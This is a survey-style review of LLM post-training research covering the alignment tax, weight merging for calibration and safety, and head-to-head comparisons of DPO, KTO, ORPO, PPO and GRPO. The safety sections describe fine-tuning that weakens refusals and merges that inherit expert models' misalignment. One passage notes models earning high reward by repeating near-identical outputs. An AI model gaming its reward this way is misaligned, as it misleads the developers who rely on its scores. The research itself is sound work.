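RLHF can make a model worse at things it could do before, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. After SFT, they aligned the model on HH-RLHF with rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on it before the next round. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first, then fell.

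Some of the remedies compared restrict the training itself, for instance by stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, or keeping the policy's outputs close to the SFT model's. Averaging interpolates between the SFT model and the aligned model after training. All the remedies lost some reward in recovering ability, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, probably because that was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

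The effect of averaging varied by layer. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the older abilities. They suggest that early layers handle basic features, such as word representations, that old and new tasks both need. They therefore gave each block its own alpha and searched for the combination with the highest reward, while holding the average of the alphas fixed. Six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the extra alphas led to overfitting the reward.

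On Zephyr beta, the DPO-trained chat model from the ORPO comparison, this method raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. On a second Zephyr model, based on Gemma, reading rose by 1.3 points and the win rate by 0.2. Merging recovered a little ability without visibly reducing chat quality, but the evidence that it improved chat is weak because standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about a point. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the alignment tax remained.

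### Overconfidence

Alignment training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Hu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets 60 right has an error of 0.30.

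Across seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 3 points at most, but it raised the calibration error from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

The table shows the results of merging the two versions of Gemma 3 12B. An alpha of 0 is the pretrained model, and an alpha of 1 is the instruction-tuned one. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count. The maths column covers the hardest problems in a set of competition questions. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and a higher score is safer. The first four columns of scores come from SLERP merges.

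| Alpha | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Maths | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At an alpha of 0.5, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had half the instruction-tuned model's calibration error. But it lost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on maths, so Hu and colleagues' description of such merges as escaping the usual trade-off fits the first two measures but not these.

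An alpha of 0.9 gives a better trade-off between calibration and capability, reducing calibration error by a fifth and lowering the IFEval and maths scores by only about a point each, but it also lowers the ToxiGen score by 28 points. If safety changed in proportion to alpha, this merge would have scored about 82 on ToxiGen instead of 58. With Llama 3.1 8B, the large drop was on IFEval, where the 0.9 merge scored only 39.2, compared with 73.0 for the instruction-tuned model, even though it beat both parents on BIG-Bench Hard.

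Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because a merge is no less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B don't quite support this, because all nine merges scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3). The pretrained model is also the wrong comparison for a developer who replaces an instruction-tuned model with a merge, since users then get a model that scores 58 instead of 83. The merges did at most about 4 points better than the instruction-tuned models on a test of hazardous knowledge, so merging mainly changed behaviour.

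Merging had benefits beyond calibration. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained parent and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. But a developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This method needs labelled examples. It keeps the ranking of the answers the same, so it can't improve accuracy, but it also doesn't disturb what the model has learned about following instructions or refusing.

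### One model for each reward

People want different things from a model, and some of those things conflict. A developer can train on a weighted sum of several rewards, but has to choose the weights before training and train again to change the balance. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing the balance after training. They start from one SFT model, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportion suits the user.

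Suppose a summarisation model trained for completeness scores 1.0 on completeness and 0.2 on factual accuracy, while one trained for accuracy scores 0.4 and 0.8. The method assumes that an equal mix of the two will score at least 0.7 on completeness and 0.5 on accuracy, the averages of the two models' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the models' weights stay close together, but it still needs to be tested on real models.

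If it holds, two training runs are enough to produce any mixture. With weighted rewards, trying every balance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would take eleven runs.

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, producing one specialist with a reward model for completeness and another with a reward model for factual accuracy. On both tasks, merging the two specialists gave scores above the straight line between them. They also trained a series of models on weighted combinations of the rewards. To compare the two approaches, they measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news against 0.340 for weighted rewards, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Merging therefore came close to weighted rewards, which required training more models, but didn't clearly beat them. They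 scored the summaries with the same reward models used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the summaries, or whether merging helps with over-optimisation.

### Merging models or mixing data

A developer with separate datasets for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness could train one model on all of them, or train a model on each and merge the models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups and used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on each group. They then merged the five models using twelve existing methods and their own method, RESM. They also trained models on three mixtures of the full data. The best mixture used Hummer, a measure of how strongly preference datasets conflict, to select examples.

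TSV-Merge was the best existing merging method. RESM builds on it by giving more weight to unusually large changes and keeping more of the main directions of change in layers where most weights barely changed. In the table, Salad-Bench measures safety and OR-Bench measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless requests. Higher is better in every column.

| Llama 3 8B | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
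|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% |
| TSV-Merge | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

The best data mixture beat simple averaging overall, and only some more elaborate merges beat the mixture. The overall gain averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and harmlessness is the average of Salad-Bench and OR-Bench. The original model refused many harmless requests, so it had a lot of room to improve on OR-Bench. About three-quarters of RESM's overall gain comes from that test, while its Salad-Bench score is lower than the original model's. Based on this table, a developer mainly worried about needless refusals would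 choose RESM, while one more concerned about harmful replies would choose the data mixture.

Neither approach was necessary for good results. The model trained only on the datasets labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.7%, nearly as much as the best mixture and more than the plain average that included it.

With Mistral 7B the gains were much smaller. The best mixture gained 1.5%, plain averaging gained almost nothing and RESM gained 3.4%. This time RESM beat the mixture on both safety tests and was about half a point worse on honesty. The best merging method is hard to predict. DELLA-TIES, which randomly drops changes before resolving sign conflicts, gained 11.1% with Llama but only 0.7% with Mistral. TSV-Merge did well with both, but it lowered accuracy in the larger test by Hitit and colleagues.

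### The case for better data in 2026

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that safety and helpfulness can conflict sharply. They trained Llama 3 with DPO on safety data, helpfulness data, or both. The helpfulness figures are win rates, with the SFT model set at 50%.

| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness |
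|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety data | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness data | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on both, one after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| DPO on both at once | 99.5% | 54.4% |

A merged model whose scores fell halfway between those of the two specialists would give 60.2% harmless replies and score 52.1% on helpfulness. It would have to score far above that to match the model trained on both datasets at once. The comparison somewhat favors mixed training, because the pairs in the last two rows came from the best and worst of 16 sampled responses, so data quality probably explains part of the difference. The order of training also mattered a great deal, so a developer who combines datasets should train on them at the same time.

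Huang and colleagues argue that merging can only choose among compromises that the existing data allows, and that many prompts involve only one goal. When the model sampled replies to purely harmful requests, over 30% received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 replies instead of 16 didn't raise the highest score. They rewrite prompts so that a good answer has to be both safe and helpful, for example by combining a dangerous request with a legitimate one, and report an average improvement of 4.6% when training on several goals at once. Their argument slightly understates what merging can do, since a merged model can sometimes beat both parents, as the merged Gemma model did on MMLU-Pro. But merging can't supply examples of a difficult balance that were missing from all the parents' training data.

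Merging has a clearer use when a developer has finished models but not their training data. Tian, Yang and colleagues (*PaSM*, 2026) merged four pairs of open models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned or reasoning version. They scored the merged models on a mixture of truthfulness, safety and calibration, and varied how much each counted. For each weighting, they chose the best merge on one set of questions and tested it on another.

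| Model pair | Better of the two originals | Best single merge |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| Mutant | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Ministral | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 73.4 |

Ministral accounts for nearly all of the average 2-point gain. For two of the four pairs, the better original model scored slightly higher than the merged one. When safety counted for more than half of the score, merging had a larger average advantage, 76.1 against 72.5.

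Tian and colleagues also tried choosing a different merge for each question. A perfect router would have scored 15 points higher than the best single merge for each goal, but the four merging routers they adapted from earlier work scored 5 to 6 points lower than a single merge. Merges of the same pair make many of the same mistakes, and a router can't improve on most questions that the single merge gets right. On truthfulness, the routers corrected about a third of the errors that another merge could have fixed, but they also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than there were fixable errors in total.

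### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a narrow task can weaken its refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Merging can help without changing the fine-tuning run. Farn and colleagues merge the models from before and after fine-tuning, and report that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the task, with no extra safety data.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a more selective method, which merges in safety-aligned weights only for layers that fine-tuning has pushed away from safe behaviour and leaves most of the fine-tuned model unchanged. The paper tests the method on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on school maths or medical questions. It merged only 28 layers in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. The Llama 3.1 model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, better than the fine-tuned model without merging, and gave fewer harmful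 replies than the original instruction-tuned model.

RESTA, which adds a safety task vector to the whole model, lost more task performance than selective merging. SafeLoRA, which projects the fine-tuning changes onto a direction associated with safety, preserved task performance well but restored less safety. Selective merging also beat SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. These tests used two sets of direct harmful requests, so they don't show how the repaired models would respond to someone who works harder to get around a refusal.

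### When merging makes safety worse

Merging can also spread bad behaviour. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular methods for combining expert models and found that the merged models inherited the experts' misalignment along with their expertise. Averaging weights doesn't distinguish changes that taught a model medicine from changes that weakened its refusals.

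Their remedy applies to merging methods that choose each model's weight by minimising a loss on sample data. They generate examples of safe replies and examples from the experts' fields, and include both in that data. In their experiments, the merged models did well on both safety and specialist tasks. This makes merging less simple, because the developer needs safety data that covers the relevant harms. The method also treats safety as one more skill to optimise, so a harm missing from the data may go unnoticed.

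Safety includes goals that can conflict. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods couldn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look dangerous. The results for Llama 3 in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* fit this finding. The strongest merges refused far fewer harmless requests than the original model but did slightly worse on safety.

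In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to classify how harmful a request is and another to refuse adversarial prompts. They then merged the two using linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. The paper's subtitle describes the failure in the merged models as refusal overwriting recognition, so merging two models trained for safety doesn't guarantee that both skills survive. The study used a single small model, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

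### Why a merged model needs its own safety tests

Safety scores for the parent models don't establish how safe a merged model is, because averaging weights doesn't average behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained five models from Llama 3, which scored between 89.8 and 92.4 on Salad-Bench. Three of the merges scored lower than all five parents, at 89.4 for TSV-Merge, 89.1 for TIES and 88.0 for DELLA-TIES. With a pass mark of 89.5, every parent would have passed and these three merges would have failed. The differences are small, but a developer could not have found them from the parents' scores alone.

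A parent model can also pass a safety test for a reason that no longer holds after merging. Suppose one model knows a lot about toxins but refuses to explain how to misuse them, while another will answer almost anything but knows too little chemistry to help an attacker. Both could pass a test for dangerous instructions, yet their merge might combine the first model's knowledge with the second's willingness to answer. This example is hypothetical, but Hammoud and colleagues found that expertise and misalignment can both carry over into a merged model.

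Passing a safety test at one merge setting is weak evidence that the model will pass at another. For Gemma 3 12B, lowering alpha from 1 to 0.9 barely affected instruction following but cut the ToxiGen score by a third. Tian and colleagues also found that even the best single merge for safety could fail on nearly a quarter of the safety questions where another merge of the same pair succeeded. A developer therefore has to test the exact merge that users will receive, and should report harmful replies and needless refusals separately. In the Llama 3 experiment, RESM's combined harmlessness score rose from 59.1 to 79.6 while its Salad-Bench score fell.

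## Experiments that compare the training methods directly

ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 in the paper that introduced it and 5.0% in the KTO paper. Both versions used Mistral 7B as the base model and UltraFeedback as the preference data. The KTO paper barely tuned ORPO and started it from an SFT model, which may be enough to explain the difference. Scores can also differ between papers when the model is the same. Zephyr beta scored 11.0% on AlpacaEval 2 in the ORPO paper and 8.1% in Lin and colleagues' work on the alignment tax.

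Each paper that introduces a method uses its own base models, data and tests, so Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, considers comparisons across these papers unreliable. A gap between two published scores can also come from the judge, or from researchers tuning their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

In a controlled experiment, researchers can use the same base model, data and tests for every method, but tuning is harder to equalise. They can give every method the same settings, which will suit some losses better than others, or the same number of trial runs.

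### Twenty losses and no clear winner

Li mostly took the first approach. The experiments consisted of about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K and were tested mainly on the dataset's other 1,319. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of model-written answers. The offline runs used the same code, optimiser and learning rate, so they differed in little except the loss. Computing time for the whole project cost roughly $705.

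In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%, KTO 50.5% and ORPO 53.9%. If the 19 comparisons with DPO were independent, the usual 5% threshold would give about a 60% chance of at least one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013, so its lead over DPO wasn't significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, with a lower score of 38.2%.

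This evidence that the losses are equivalent is weaker than it may seem. Li writes that five runs per loss were enough to detect differences of one point, but DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If two losses both vary that much, one has to beat the other by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so a real advantage of 3 or 4 points would usually have gone undetected. A software fault had also made supposedly random runs identical, and 12 of the 20 losses still ended training with exactly the same loss value all five times, which is hard to reconcile with the different accuracies Li reports for those runs.

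ORPO's lead may come from its SFT term. Plain SFT scored 54.4% at this size, slightly above ORPO and well above DPO, so any loss that includes some imitation had an advantage. The experiment doesn't test ORPO as a replacement for SFT, because the Instruct models had already been trained with SFT.

SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. Its loss takes the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, multiplies it by beta and subtracts a target margin. With Li's beta of 0.1 and target of 0.5, the difference has to reach 5 to meet the target, which would make a typical token in the chosen answer about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. The difference in the running example is 0.3. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately and found SimPO within 3 points of DPO on all their main tests.

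### Rankings that change with model size

Li also trained a smaller set of methods at four sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The last column uses a looser scoring rule that accepts correct answers in the wrong format.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
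| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SFT was the best offline method at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion, while SimPO went from last to first. Li concludes that results from small models don't predict the ranking at 7 billion parameters.

Much of SimPO's rise comes from formatting. Under the looser rule it falls from first place to fourth, behind DPO, KTO and another DPO variant, IPO. The scoring rule matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model got 62.9% right under the looser rule but only 10.7% under the strict one. One DPO run raised that model's strict score to 16.5% but cut its looser score to 42.9%.

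SFT still declines after the change of rule, possibly because its training answers stayed the same at every model size. If each model wrote its own preference pairs, the larger models also had better answers to learn from, so the ranking may have changed because of the data as well as the size.

At 7 billion parameters, DPO led KTO by 3.6 points, or 48 problems out of 1,319. Under the looser rule, the lead falls to 2.5 points. Each score effectively comes from a single run, because the software fault made the repeats identical. KTO's runs at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so DPO's lead at 7 billion is only modest evidence in its favor.

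The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, which suggests it didn't cause the change in ranking, but Li lacked the resources to check this with full training at the largest size.

GRPO was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points ahead of DPO, but it took about six times as long to train as SFT. The differences between versions of GRPO mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. A version that computes its update for whole responses instead of individual tokens reached 39.6% after one pass over the data, and a third version collapsed to 5.2%.

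The methods scored almost the same on other tests. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.5 points of one another on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on three general reasoning tests. The GSM8K ranking is therefore of little use to a developer training a general assistant.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Users often ask a model for things its preference data didn't cover. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared how SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO perform on such requests. They used LoRA to train two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each task had a source domain with human preference labels and a target domain without them.

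In the first task, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then also summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives Llama's win rates in percent and a measure of variety, which is zero when 16 summaries of the same article all mean the same thing. ORPO has two entries, one with a separate SFT stage and one without.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Variety on news |
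|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| KTO after SFT | 81.1 | 51.1 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 61.0 and 64.2 | 35.3 and 47.6 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 0.35 |

DPO and GRPO did equally well on news, but DPO did much better on Reddit posts, so its win rate fell by 31.8 points between the two domains while GRPO's fell by only 3.8. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these drops that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain, but there is no evidence in the table that DPO's better results on Reddit posts made it worse elsewhere. PPO had the best change between domains, a gain of 15.4 points, mainly because training left it worse on Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from.

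The two columns of win rates also compare the models with different human summaries. The pretrained Llama won 45.0% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news, so some drop was likely with any method. For someone who needs news summaries, the news score is a better guide than the gap between the two scores. DPO, PPO and GRPO are level on news, and KTO is 7 points behind DPO.

The learning rates may have put KTO at a disadvantage. KTO's was 0.0000008 and DPO's was 0.00001, about twelve times higher, whereas the KTO paper recommends giving KTO a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's.

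For OLMo, by contrast, DPO without an SFT stage scored 41.1% on Reddit posts and 40.1% on news, almost the same as the pretrained model. The gap between the two domains was only one point because the model had learned very little. When an SFT stage on both domains came first, DPO reached 87.8% on Reddit posts and 66.9% on news.

The SFT stage also affected Llama's results. After SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit preferences, the model won 56.8% of comparisons on news. Adding a second SFT stage on Reddit data just before DPO raised the win rate to 65.6%. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO works better when the starting model already writes text like the preference data.

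### Preference data written by a teacher

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a cheap way to get preference data for the target domain. They had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, write new responses to the target prompts, then labelled each new response as chosen and the dataset's original response as rejected, without having anyone compare the two.

| Llama trained on teacher-made data | News win rate | Variety on news |
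|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 82.4 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 80.2 | 0.25 |

Every method in this table had a win rate on news at least 20 points higher than its Reddit-trained version, and the five methods now differed by less than 5 points. SFT on the teacher's summaries did at least as well as every preference method. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they compared training on a strong model's labels with training on its answers. Using a tenth of the data gave almost the same results.

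Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher write Reddit summaries, to separate the effect of its skill from the effect of the domain. SFT on those summaries gave a win rate of 44.2% on news, compared with 36.1% for the original Reddit summaries and 83.4% for the teacher's news summaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on good examples in the right domain.

The size of the gain depends partly on the judge. In a sample of news pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response to the original human summary 96.5% of the time. The final test also compared model summaries with human ones, so a student that copied the teacher well was almost certain to win. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people only on the helpfulness task, so it is unclear how readers would rate these summaries.

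The loss of variety is severe. SFT on the original news summaries scored 0.30, so the teacher's text caused the fall to 0.07, not the subject matter. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a template that begins "The article discusses" and continues with what the author argues or recommends. The template appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of the human ones. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't penalise this repetition. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, probably because they trained on the student's own responses and used the teacher's data only for the reward model.

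### From engineering questions to cooking questions

The methods differed much less on the second task, which used questions and answers from two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. On cooking questions, the pretrained Llama scored 61.4%, compared with 60.1% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.5% after DPO on engineering preferences. Teacher-made data raised Llama's score to about 76% with either SFT or DPO. It didn't help OLMo, which scored 66.7% after SFT on either the teacher's answers or the forum's own cooking answers.

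The small differences are partly due to the judge. When asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey help to flavour it, the engineering-trained DPO model replied at length about fat, smoke and oven fires. The ordinary judge tended to accept such answers as helpful, so Karouzos and colleagues ran a second judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum.

| Llama on cooking questions | Ordinary judge | Judge that considers style |
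|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% |
| SFT on both forums, DPO on engineering | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| SFT and DPO on teacher-made cooking data | 75.5% | 79.0% |

How the first two models rank depends on the judge's instructions. Neither judge is clearly right, because someone with a practical question may not mind an engineer's answer. In the human check, the ordinary judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

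### Refusing unfamiliar harmful requests

In their third task, Karouzos and colleagues trained on preferences about cybercrime and tested on requests involving violence and physical harm. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. It doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would score very well.

Training on cybercrime alone transferred poorly. After SFT, both models scored around 40% on violent prompts. With OLMo, ORPO scored between 39% and 43%, below the pretrained model's 48.2%. KTO did best without teacher-made data, reaching 76.5% with OLMo when it skipped the SFT stage, compared with 58.1% for DPO. With Llama, KTO's score ranged from 35.5% to 70.5% depending on the training that came before it, so its advantage was unreliable.

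Training on teacher-made refusals raised the scores for SFT, KTO, ORPO and GRPO above 95% with both Llama and OLMo. PPO never reached that level, and DPO reached it only with Llama. OLMo scored 95.6% after SFT on these refusals, but adding DPO on the same data cut its score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO didn't cause this drop. A developer who relies on SFT for safety should therefore test the model again after preference training.

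Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety pairs. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests it should have refused. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are datasets that weren't used in training.

| Training | Same dataset as training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
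|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

All four preference methods did well on familiar requests, but only DPO and PPO stayed reliable on both unfamiliar sets. Wrongful refusals were at most 2.2%, so the two methods didn't achieve this by refusing everything. The SFT model is a weak baseline because it had seen no safety data.

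PPO's result also shows that training with a good reward model can prevent far more harmful answers than using it only to select responses. Janiak and colleagues used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, with more varied sampling. The chosen responses still answered 73.9% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests, compared with 2.0% for the PPO model, because the SFT model rarely wrote a refusal that could be selected.

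Both experiments took their safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, yet KTO beat DPO in one and clearly lost in the other. The SFT stage explains part of the conflict. KTO's large lead came from runs that skipped SFT, and DPO was also weakest without SFT in the KTO paper's experiments. When both methods followed SFT on a mixture of the two domains, OLMo scored 65.7% with DPO and 65.0% with KTO on violent prompts. Janiak and colleagues always started from an SFT model. They also gave KTO a beta of 0.5 and DPO 0.1, which held the KTO policy more tightly to a starting model that answered most harmful requests.

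The safest method did not perform best on every measure. DPO and KTO gave the most accurate answers to unfamiliar instructions but were often wordier than the SFT model, while PPO was more concise. Llama 3.1 70B judged these qualities, and its safety judgements matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time. It had drafted the reference answers for the two unfamiliar safety sets, which may have favoured models with a similar writing style.

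### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave each algorithm the same tuning budget. It tested every combination of three values for each of three settings per algorithm, and included more than 3,500 training runs in total. The base model was Gemma 2B, and the tasks were Reddit summaries and the HH-RLHF dialogues.

DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N cloning and REINFORCE performed best. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own responses. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning method from 1992 that makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward, without PPO's clipping. KTO and PPO were also tested but were not in the top group, and ORPO was not tested.

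PPO's absence doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues, who both found PPO ahead of DPO, because those comparisons relied mainly on offline DPO. Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, which shares one of PPO's main advantages. Their result therefore supports online training more than it supports the DPO loss.

The final ranking is also imprecise. The judge, Gemma 7B, was right about 70% of the time. If an algorithm truly won 60% of its comparisons and the judge's mistakes were random, the measured win rate would be

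0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

A lead of 10 points over an even result would shrink to 4, and with 200 prompts the standard error is about 3.5 points. The experiment can separate good algorithms from bad ones but can't rank the top five. The tuning was also incomplete, because DPO's best learning rate in every task was the lowest one tested, and a lower one might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues also warn that some models earned high rewards by repeating nearly the same output.

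### KTO's uneven record

KTO looked like the best choice in an early comparison. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO, which adds an SFT term to a DPO-like term that needs no reference model. After SFT, KTO did best on every benchmark except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with an especially clear lead in maths. Without SFT, DPO and IPO did badly in conversation, but KTO and CPO did not.

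Saeidi and colleagues' results for a model that had already been instruction-tuned don't support their conclusion that KTO consistently beat the other methods. KTO and DPO tied at 7.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by GPT-4, and IPO scored 7.60. KTO beat DPO on GSM8K (38.3% to 33.6%) but trailed it on truthfulness (67.0% to 68.2%). All the methods did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 training pairs. This may be because preference training needs little data, but it could equally be because the settings caused overfitting on larger sets.

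*From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) used preference training to sort clinical interviews into four mental-health categories, and KTO failed completely. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which is averaged over the categories and has a maximum of 1. With training data balanced between categories, ORPO scored 0.38 and DPO 0.35, while KTO's best score was 0.12 under every condition. KTO's average recall was exactly 0.25, which is what a model gets by giving every interview the same label. This suggests a faulty set-up or unsuitable settings, so the result is weak evidence of how KTO compares with a working DPO run.

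### Where the results agree and clash

| Experiment | Parameters | Preference data | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 1.5 billion | Model-written maths answers | Exact answers | GRPO first; SFT and ORPO ahead of DPO and KTO |
| Li | 7 billion | Model-written maths answers | Exact answers | DPO ahead of KTO, and both ahead of SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | Human preferences in one domain | GPT-5-nano, moderation tool | Data and SFT stage matter more than the loss |
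| Janiak and colleagues | 7 billion | Instructions and safety pairs | Llama 3.1 70B | DPO and PPO safest, ORPO least safe of the four |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2 billion | Summaries and dialogue | Reward models, Gemma 7B | Online DPO and GRPO in the top group; KTO and PPO outside it |
| Saeidi and colleagues | 7 billion | UltraFeedback | GPT-4, exact answers | KTO mostly ahead of DPO |

The clearest shared finding is that the choice of loss usually matters less than the data and the starting model. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments with teacher-made news summaries, five methods each gained at least 20 points and finished within 5 points of one another. Ivison and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Training on fresh samples also looks useful, at least when the model can produce good responses. In Li's experiments, GRPO was slightly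 behind DPO with the smallest model and well ahead with the next size up.

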